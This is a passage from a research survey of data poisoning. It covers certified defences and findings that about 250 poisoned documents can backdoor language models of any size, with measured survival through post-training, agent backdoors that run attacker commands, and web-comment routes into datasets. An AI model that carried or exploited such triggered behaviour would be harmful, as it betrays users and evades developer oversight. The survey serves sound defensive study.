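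Suppose there are 250 parts, and 180 models classify a photograph as a dog, 40 as a parrot and 30 as something else. The most an attacker can achieve with one inserted image is to turn a "dog" vote into a "parrot" vote, which reduces the gap of 140 by two. After 70 insertions, both classes have 110 votes. DPA resolves ties in favour of the class that comes first in its list, so the prediction withstands 70 insertions if "dog" comes before "parrot" and 69 if it does not. In general, the certified number is

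ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. An altered image counts as a deletion plus an insertion, which can affect two parts, so the same prediction withstands only about 35 altered images.

More parts allow larger certificates but leave each model with less data. The table shows this trade-off in Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

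| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

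On MNIST, the vote remains accurate even when each model is trained on only 20 digits. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls to 70.2% with 50 parts, and the certificate covers nine insertions or four altered images. The 250 altered photographs in the sticker example count as 500 changes. A certificate cannot cover more changes than half the number of parts, so covering these would require at least 1,000 parts of 50 images each and a nearly unanimous vote. With that many parts, the vote is wrong on more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images.

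The certificate is pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker controls every model trained on a poisoned example. With 50 parts, each model would train on about five poisoned examples, which may be too few to implant a backdoor. DPA could therefore work against attacks that its certificate does not cover, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and each model takes only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, this version of DPA withstood 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of 89.0%. It offers no guarantee against stickers, because that attack changes the images too.

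The certificate guarantees that the poison did not change the prediction for a given test image, including any sticker on it, but the prediction may still be wrong. If a sticker covers the dog's face, models trained on clean data could also misclassify the image. For backdoors, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore also assumes that the trigger does not work without poisoned training data.

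*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data differently, using each example in several models according to a fixed pattern, which increases the certified numbers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can achieve. If the conjecture is true, both this method and the earlier one come within a constant factor of that limit when their models learn from as little data as possible, so there may be little room for further improvement. If a model needs 1,000 images to be useful, 50,000 images make only 50 parts, and the certificate cannot cover more than 25 poisoned examples. If a model needed only 100 images, that maximum would rise to 250.

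### Random subsets and noise

DPA's certificate holds whatever images the attacker inserts. If the attacker can make only small changes, a defender can hide them by adding random noise to the images. An earlier method, RAB, trains many models on noisy copies of the whole dataset and combines their predictions by vote, but each copy still contains every poisoned image.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine noise with bagging, in which each model trains on a small random sample of the data. At a poison rate of 2%, a sample of 50 images contains one poisoned image on average, so the noise has much less poisoned data to mask. They prove a limit on how much the attacker can change the distribution of these noisy samples, and therefore on how many of the models' votes can change. The limit also accounts for a trigger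 on the test image.

The new method was tested against backdoors with correct labels on a version of MNIST that contains only the digits 1 and 7. It still certified over 45% of test images at a poison rate of 2%, or about 260 of the 13,007 training images, while RAB certified nothing useful beyond 0.5%. However, the attacker could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that equals turning one black pixel white. In the same paper's tests on ordinary MNIST without a trigger, allowing twice that distance removed nearly all the benefit of adding noise to bagging.

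The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, requiring 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Because the votes come from random samples, the certificate, unlike DPA's, has a small probability of being wrong, which Rose and Oprea set at 0.1%.

### Tracking every set of weights the attacker could reach

Both approaches replace one model with many. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify a single model by following its training one mini-batch at a time. For every weight, their method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps an interval that contains all the values an attacker could produce. At each step, it computes a lower limit Δ(L) and an upper limit Δ(U) on the average gradient, then updates the interval:

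θ(L) ← θ(L) − η · Δ(U) and θ(U) ← θ(U) − η · Δ(L)

The bounds on the gradient must account for any poison in the current batch and for the uncertainty about the weights from earlier batches. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must also clip the per-example gradients, because otherwise one example could move the weights any distance.

A model with a single weight θ shows why the interval widens. Suppose each batch has ten examples, the learning rate is 0.1, and every clean example has the gradient θ, which pulls the weight towards zero. The attacker controls one example per batch, and clipping keeps every gradient between −1 and 1. Training starts at θ = 0.

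In the first batch, the nine clean gradients are zero and the poisoned one shifts the average by at most 0.1, so the weight ends up between −0.01 and 0.01. In the second batch, each clean gradient can also be anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01. The method pairs the highest weight with the lowest gradient, although a weight of 0.01 has a clean gradient of 0.01, which moves the weight back towards zero. The interval therefore becomes ±0.0209, while the attacker can reach only ±0.0191. After 25 batches, the interval is about ±0.85, while the attacker can reach only about ±0.10.

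The certificate remains valid, but the interval eventually contains too many possible models for the certificate to be useful. The method also calculates the worst poison for each weight separately, although in a network with many weights, no single set of poisoned examples could be the worst for all of them at once. According to Sosnin and colleagues, the limits generally weaken exponentially with the network's depth, and useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual.

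The certificate also counts poisoned examples per batch instead of per dataset. In the sticker example, some batches contain more than one sticker, so a guarantee for one poisoned example per batch would not apply.

Sosnin and colleagues tested small networks that predict household electricity use, with batches of 10,000 records. For larger networks, they assumed that pretraining was clean and certified only the fine-tuning of the last, fully connected layers. One of these networks predicts steering angles from a car's camera, and another distinguishes normal from abnormal retinal scans, with 6,000 scans in each batch. If the attacker could change only labels, fine-tuning was guaranteed not to reduce the retinal network's accuracy with up to about 600 poisoned scans per batch. The guarantee against backdoors was much weaker. Even without poisoned training data, the certified accuracy fell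 below 50% if the trigger could change each pixel by 0.009.

They also compared their method, Abstract Gradient Training, with DPA on MNIST, with an attacker who changes only labels. DPA gave a better guarantee at every attack size, but it used 3,000 models. Abstract Gradient Training needs only one and typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the framework to machine unlearning and differential privacy.

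Exact calculation avoids the widening intervals, but so far it works only for tiny problems. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the strongest possible attack, and therefore the exact guarantee, for one fixed batch order and one set of starting weights. They used models with a single linear layer and datasets of 80 to 320 examples. On one set of 100 points, the solver proved within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it still gave valid but looser guarantees. The earlier interval methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all these experiments.

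### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy also limits the effect of any poison. A training method is ε-differentially private if changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The outcome could be that the finished model classifies a particular dog with a sticker as a parrot, and the probability comes from the randomness in training. The attacker can change k examples one at a time, and each change multiplies the limit by e^ε again. This property is called group privacy:

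P(outcome with k changed examples) ≤ e^(kε) · P(outcome with clean data)

Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 0.1% chance of making the mistake, and ε is 0.1. Ten poisoned examples can raise that chance to at most 0.27%, 50 examples can raise it to at most 15%, and 69 can raise it to at most 99%. From 70 examples onwards, the limit exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. With ε = 1, this happens from seven examples onwards. To keep the chance at or below 1% against 250 poisoned examples, ε would have to be about 0.009, which requires far more noise.

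Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved the corresponding result for an attacker who wants to minimise some measure of the trained model, such as its distance from a model the attacker prefers. If the measure cannot be negative, changing k examples can reduce its average to no less than e^(−kε) times its original value.

DP-SGD's guarantee is weaker because it adds a small allowance δ to the limit on each probability. Under this guarantee, Ma and colleagues' bound no longer rules out a cost of zero once the attacker changes enough examples. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and a cost that starts at its maximum, 93 examples are enough. Rose and Oprea cite Liu and others (2023), who later improved the group-privacy analysis for the kind of noise and sampling that DP-SGD uses.

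In Ma and colleagues' experiments, attacks did less damage than the theory allows. Either differential privacy protects better than the bound guarantees, or stronger attacks exist. The guarantee compares private training on poisoned data with private training on clean data, so a private model can satisfy it and still be much easier to poison than an undefended one, as Oprea and Jagielski found for some models.

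### Comparing sources instead of single examples

These guarantees treat every example separately. A different kind of guarantee is possible if the defender knows which examples came from the same source. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) study how to learn from data supplied by many people when a small share of them are malicious. A "batch" in their paper is a group of examples from one source, not a mini-batch.

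One of their examples is a phone keyboard that learns which word people mean by a particular typo. Suppose there are two possible words, and people mean each half the time. A tenth of the users are malicious and always report the first word. If every user contributes one report, the first word's share rises from 50% to 55%, and no single report looks suspicious.

If every user contributes 100 reports, honest users will report the first word about 50 times, usually within five or so. A user who reports it 100 times is easy to identify. To avoid standing out, malicious users might report it 55 times, which raises the overall share by only half a percentage point.

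Qiao and Valiant prove that the lowest achievable error is proportional to b/√m, where b is the share of malicious sources and m is the number of examples from each source. A hundred times as many examples per source reduces the error tenfold. Adding more sources cannot reduce it below this level, because some malicious contributions are indistinguishable from honest variation. Their proof that an algorithm can achieve this error applies only when fewer than about one in 900 sources is malicious.

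Their first algorithm examines every subset of the possible outcomes, so it becomes impractical when there are more than a few dozen outcomes. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gives a faster algorithm with slightly larger error. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) also proposes an estimator. According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), that estimator needs a number of sources roughly proportional to n/b², where n is the number of possible outcomes.

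All these results concern simple probability distributions, not deep networks. They explain why photographs with stickers should be easier to identify in one contributor's lot than scattered through the dataset, but they do not establish how well a defender could compare one lot with another, or what a network would learn from the poisoned photographs that the defender missed.

### When one poisoned example is enough

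Without a defence, even one poisoned example may be enough to implant a backdoor. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that this can happen in linear models and in ReLU networks, a common type in which a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Earlier proofs for a single poisoned example assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or its exact distribution. Here the attacker needs only general facts, including the size of the training set, the training method, the model design, and limits on the size of inputs and outputs. For ReLU networks, the attacker also needs a limit on how quickly the output changes near the poisoned example.

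The proof for linear classifiers uses the fact that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to every clean example. The gradients from clean examples therefore do little to cancel a change to the weights in that direction. If the poisoned example is a long enough vector, training keeps moving the weights towards it until the model classifies it as the attacker wants. The trigger then adds a large multiple of the same example to a test input, which outweighs the input's own features.

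The poisoned example must have a length of roughly n · τ · R, where n is the number of clean examples, R is the maximum length of a clean example, and τ is an upper limit on the cosine similarity between the poison and any clean example. For 50,000 images the size of those in CIFAR-10, a random direction almost certainly has a cosine similarity below 0.1 with all of them. With τ = 0.1, the poisoned example would have to be about 5,000 times as long as the longest valid image, so a check on the range of pixel values would reject it.

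Peinemann and colleagues report that much shorter poisoned examples achieved an ASR of 100% on real data, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, without noticeably affecting clean accuracy. They deliberately did not study whether a defender could detect the poison. Clipping would weaken the mechanism, because in a linear classifier a poisoned example's gradient is proportional to its length. DPA's guarantee is unaffected, since even an extremely long example can change only one vote.

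### Why a stronger trigger can weaken the attack

The one-poison attack increases the strength of the trigger at test time along with the length of the poisoned example. In practice, the test trigger's strength may be fixed, for example by the size of a sticker on a sign. Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyse the case where the attacker can strengthen the trigger only in the training data. They find that as the training trigger's strength α increases, the attack's success first rises and then falls, while clean accuracy keeps rising.

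They measure how far the model's weights point in the direction of the trigger. For models trained with squared loss, this alignment is approximately

h(α) = pα / (q + rα²)

where p, q and r are positive numbers that depend on the data, the poison rate and the regularisation. If all three are 1, the alignment is 0.50 at α = 1, 0.40 at α = 2 and only 0.10 at α = 10. A weak trigger leaves little trace in the weights, while a very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model needs only a small weight in the trigger's direction. The best strength for the attacker is √(q/r), which is higher when poison is rarer. Reducing the poison rate to a tenth raises it about threefold.

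In the one-poison attack, a longer poisoned example also needs a smaller weight, but the attacker compensates with a larger trigger at test time. The two results therefore do not contradict each other.

The theory assumes two classes whose examples follow Gaussian distributions of the same shape, a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, and models with a single layer of weights. It also assumes that the number of input values grows in proportion to the number of examples. Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison and a 2 × 2 pixel trigger. This supports the theory beyond its assumptions, but only in a simple setting.

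They also found that a trigger of a given strength does the most damage in the direction in which the clean data varies least, because clean examples do little to constrain the model there. The corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used on MNIST in 2017 is an extreme case, since it was dark in every clean image. For linear models, Peinemann and colleagues prove that a poisoned example in a direction where the clean data is constant can leave predictions on clean data unchanged, so no test on clean images would reveal the backdoor. Cropping borders that are dark in every clean image would prevent attackers from using those pixels.

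## 2021 to 2026: language models and the finding that the count of poisoned documents matters

The certificates in the previous section are stated as a number of poisoned examples, whereas most papers on attacks report a poison rate. On a benchmark of fixed size, each can be calculated from the other. The distinction matters for language models because developers train larger models on more text. An attacker who must poison a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, has to write more documents as models grow, unless a fixed number, such as 250, is enough for a model of any size.

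### 300 poisoned images among 50,000 or 3 million

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes an attack on models that learn from captioned images. These models have one network for images and another for text. In each mini-batch, training pulls the representation of every image towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. Nobody has to label the images, so developers can collect them from the web without review, and an attacker can contribute some. The poisoned examples were images with a small patch and a caption that described the target class.

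Carlini and Terzis fixed the number of poisoned images and varied the size of the training set. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked about equally well in training sets of 50,000 and 3 million examples. With 75, it worked just as well up to about a million examples and then weakened. They suggest that once the number of poisoned images passes a threshold, enlarging the dataset doesn't protect the model.

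Each batch held 1,024 examples. With 300 poisoned images, a batch contained about six of them on average in the smallest dataset and 0.1 in the largest, where about 90% of batches had none. This sixtyfold difference in density hardly affected the result.

To save computation, these comparisons measured how similar the representations of two unrelated images become when both carry the patch, rather than the ASR. In a direct test, 300 poisoned images among 3 million gave an ASR of about 50%. Model size mattered more than dataset size. A network with 1 million parameters (adjustable weights) never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with about 30 million always did.

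### What a rate of 0.1% meant for language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, mostly from web pages. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of this text. But a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish was effective at rates as low as 0.001%, and it worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. Souly and colleagues point out that Zhang's team trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned documents.

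In practice, larger models are trained on more text. A common rule, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. The table applies this rule to four model sizes, using an average length of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents that make up 0.1% | Share of tokens in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
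| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

If an attack's success depended on the proportion of training documents that were poisoned, an attack on the largest model would need over twenty times as many poisoned documents as an attack on the smallest.

### 250 documents in 72 models

Souly and colleagues tested this in 2025 by pretraining models of these four sizes from scratch. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

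The backdoor was again the one that produces gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. To measure success, they let the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the predicted probability of token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has a high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict. Souly and colleagues counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

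With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and the continuations without the trigger remained coherent. The attack failed with 100 documents. The models learned the backdoor at similar stages of training. At any given stage, all of them had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents, but the larger ones had trained on far more clean text.

The paper's title describes the required number as "near-constant", which the experiment supports only roughly. It included no runs between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so it could not have detected a requirement that rose from 110 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. Even that increase would be small compared with the growth in training text.

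The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and evidence on larger ones is thin. *Gaperon* (2025) describes English-French models of up to 24 billion parameters, which the developers deliberately trained to switch language in response to triggers. The 8-billion and 24-billion models responded to the triggers more than 98% of the time. But each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples, so this does not show whether a few hundred would have been enough. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training, so a comparison between sizes may depend on when sensitivity is measured.

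### Why clean text does not dilute the poison

The update rule for SGD suggests why the count matters. Over one pass through the data, the poisoned documents change the weights by

−(η/B) · Σ(poisoned) gⱼ

This sum does not depend on the size of the dataset. Doubling the clean text doubles the number of batches, but the sum still has 250 terms. Clean text can weaken the backdoor only by moving the weights back, and it does little of this because it rarely contains the trigger. This is a simplification, since the learning rate changes during training and each gradient depends on the current weights. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models may make up for any dilution because they learn more from each example.

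Very few training batches would contain a poisoned document. Suppose the 13-billion-parameter model trained on batches of about 2.1 million tokens, the size used for Pythia, a family of open language models. Training would then take about 124,000 batches, of which at most 250 would contain a poisoned document, nearly always just one. A defence that compares examples within a batch would have to examine around 500 batches to find one poisoned document.

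### Why denser batches needed more poison

Souly and colleagues also studied the make-up of the batches, using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Its developers had published checkpoints from throughout its training, so the researchers could resume from the halfway point with poisoned data. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. When they varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, the attack success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

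They then separately varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and the spacing of those batches (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The spacing made little difference, but when the share was higher, the model had to train on more poisoned samples before the attack worked.

Each batch held 1,024 samples. If 10% of the samples in each poisoned batch are poisoned, about 1,000 poisoned samples are spread over ten batches and influence ten updates, whereas at 50% they influence only two. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, but they did not test this. The idea is plausible because all the gradients in a batch are computed from the same weights. Hundreds of similar poisoned samples in one batch therefore push the weights in much the same direction, while samples in a later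 batch can teach the model what the first update did not.

If the hypothesis is right, spreading the poison thinly over many batches, as ordinary shuffling does, does not help a defender. The effect was visible only at densities far above those of a realistic attack, so it is weak evidence about whether one poisoned sample per batch works better than two.

In another test, the researchers gave the model fully poisoned batches after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps. With the learning rate held equal, four such batches produced a high attack success rate (ASR) in all three cases, so having already seen more clean text did not protect the model.

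### Fine-tuning, and where in the data the poison lies

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate.

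They found the same on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The backdoor that switches to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an ASR of 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They summarised these results with the formula

ASR ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. According to this formula, a hundredfold increase from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given ASR by only about five. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit equally well. The learning rate had a much larger effect. When they reduced it to a sixteenth, the number needed for an ASR of 80% rose from 20 to 90.

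The position of the poison mattered too. In the experiments with Llama, they placed it at random, at the beginning or at the end:

| Position of the poison | Result |
|---|---|
| Spread at random | Most effective |
| All at the beginning | Mostly ineffective, because later clean examples wore the backdoor away |
| All at the end, constant learning rate | Effective with about 100 poisoned examples or more, but not with 20 |
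| All at the end, falling learning rate | Ineffective, because the last updates were too small |

Surprisingly, 20 examples at the end failed to implant the backdoor, although 20 at the beginning did so before the clean examples weakened it. Souly and colleagues suspect that the clean fine-tuning made the harmful behaviour harder to learn, but they have no firm explanation.

Random shuffling, the normal practice, is therefore the best of these orders for the attacker. A developer who trusts some sources more than others could train on the less trusted ones first. The results suggest this might help, but the experiments did not test it as a defence.

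### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clean data made little difference to the attack in these experiments, but in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the poison hardly worked without clean data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up traits from such data. Every prompt in the poisoned examples contained the trigger, the name Michael.

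After fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, written without the instruction and for prompts that didn't mention Michael. With these added, the model answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Extra training did not explain the change, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German.

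Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the cause of the trait ambiguous. It could belong to the name or to the task of continuing a list, and training tends to attribute it to the task. Clean lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the cause. They express this in a simple regression model, where the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation with the trigger is

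L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + q·n))

m is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions likewise reduced the German answers to zero.

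This result makes source lots harder to inspect. A developer who trains a test model on one contributor's lot alone might find nothing, because the contrast that activates the poison comes from other contributors' data.

Clarke and colleagues also varied the batch size, using 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists:

| Batch size | Poisoned examples per batch, on average | Runs with any German answers | Highest share of German answers in any run |
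|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 32 and 64 | Between 0.08 and 0.32 | None of nine | 0% |
| 128 | 0.64 | One of three | 30% |
| 256 | 1.27 | All three | 24% |

The backdoor appeared only when batches held close to one poisoned example on average, even though the smaller batches gave the model more updates. But one per batch is not a general minimum, since with 1,500 poisoned lists the attack still worked at an average of 0.48 per batch. Poisoned documents were probably far sparser in the batches used to train Souly and colleagues' largest models. Those documents contained the gibberish itself, whereas the number lists carry only a faint trace of the German instruction, which clean gradients may outweigh more easily.

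The optimiser also mattered. In a related test by Clarke and colleagues, a smaller model learned the backdoor from the number lists when trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, but never when trained with plain SGD. Nearly all their language experiments trained small add-on matrices instead of the full set of weights, so the findings may not carry over to pretraining.

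### How poisoned text could enter a web-scale dataset

A small number of poisoned documents is a threat only if an attacker can get them into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. But Wikipedia is a small part of newer datasets, and makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

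Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore examined public comment sections, which appear across the web. They inserted text into stored copies of web pages, so that no live website was affected, and followed it through the usual steps of building a dataset. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. The inserted comments survived the extraction of plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the final dataset is the product:

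0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Pages with poisoned comments passed the filters at a similar rate to pages with their original comments, 7.2% of which passed. Poisoning through online advertisements did not work because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

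The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. It counts every page with a comment section as open to posting, although some require an account and moderators may delete the poisoned comments they find. The comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, while the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. It is unknown whether 250 pages with one poisoned comment each would have the same effect.

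To test whether such comments change a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor. The poison had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. It shifted the models' preferences at rates between 0.001% and 0.1% of tokens, but later fine-tuning on clean data removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%.

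### Whether a backdoor survives later training

After pretraining, a language model usually goes through several more stages of training before release. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Other methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. An attacker who poisons only the pretraining data needs the backdoor to survive these later stages.

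Clean pretraining alone weakened the backdoor slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate declined at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the batches, though three mixtures were too few to show a pattern. The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. At first, some phrases that resembled the trigger also activated the backdoor, but they soon stopped doing so. A backdoor implanted early may therefore be harder to discover by accident.

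Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour was much more effective. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the Pythia models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%. They did not test a realistic sequence of later training stages, and they describe earlier findings on this question as inconclusive.

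Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attackers who can poison more than one of these later stages. They fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) gave an ASR above 90%. DPO or reinforcement learning on clean data then lowered the ASR to nearly zero, so the backdoor seemed to be gone.

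The backdoor returned when the attacker had also poisoned the preference data. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning only the refusals, at rates up to 4%, gave an attack success rate of 0% after clean DPO. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%. With reinforcement learning, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, but poisoning both worked on the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the clean training had deactivated the first backdoor without removing it, and that testing single stages underestimates the risk.

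They also report that splitting a total budget of 1.5% between SFT and DPO works better than using it all on DPO, which gave an ASR of 92.8%. The percentages refer to different datasets, so adding them does not give a common measure of effort, which weakens the comparison. Half a per cent of the refusals is only about 22 examples.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

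The backdoor survived in all three models, but it was strongest in the largest. With a trigger that can occur in a user's ordinary requests, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. A rare trigger that the attacker has to place in the agent's input worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. The poisoned models almost never ran the command without a trigger, and they performed as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

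Allowing 32 attempts makes these figures much higher than an ordinary ASR. If every prompt had an 8% chance of success per attempt, the backdoor would appear at least once on 93% of prompts. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is appropriate because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times.

They cite Souly and colleagues as showing that backdoors survive SFT and DPO, but Souly and colleagues reported the opposite from a small fine-tuning test and did not test DPO. The results are easier to reconcile if survival depends on whether later training contradicts the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained directly against the language switch, and the clean stages in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments taught the model to prefer harmless answers, the opposite of the triggered behaviour. The clean training of Hu and colleagues' agents did not specifically correct the response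 to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar split in 2024, with the gibberish backdoor surviving later training and a backdoor for harmful requests mostly not surviving. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

The agent experiments also limit how far the figure of 250 documents applies. A rate of 0.1% corresponded to roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. With only 2,500 and the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues' attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts per prompt, compared with 20.0% at the full rate in the same series. They ran each of the lower rates only once and did not try the more effective trigger at these rates. A few hundred documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, but nobody has yet shown that so few can implant a complex action that survives the rest of training.

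## 2024 to 2026: filtering poisoned text before and during language-model training

Since a large dataset does not protect a language model by itself, the developer has to find the poisoned documents or make them harmless. Many filters for image classifiers, such as spectral signatures, examine one class at a time and look for examples that differ from the rest. A text generator has no classes, because it learns to produce whole answers and nearly every answer in its training data is different. From 2024, researchers built new defences for text generators, mostly for the small datasets used in fine-tuning.

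### GraCeFul: clustering the gradients of whole answers

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who publishes a poisoned question-answering dataset that a developer then uses for fine-tuning. When a question contains the trigger, the dataset gives the correct answer followed by an invitation to click a malicious link.

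They first tried existing defences on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, with 10% of the data poisoned. CleanGen, which compares the model's word choices with a second model's while it answers, stopped the attacks but lowered accuracy on one dataset from about 63% to between 29% and 34%. CUBE, which clusters the model's internal representations, found all the poisoned examples in that dataset but also discarded more than a third of the clean ones.

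Their own method, GraCeFul, uses gradients, because every training example has one whatever the task:

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the output layer, the matrix of weights that turns the model's last internal representation into a score for every possible token.
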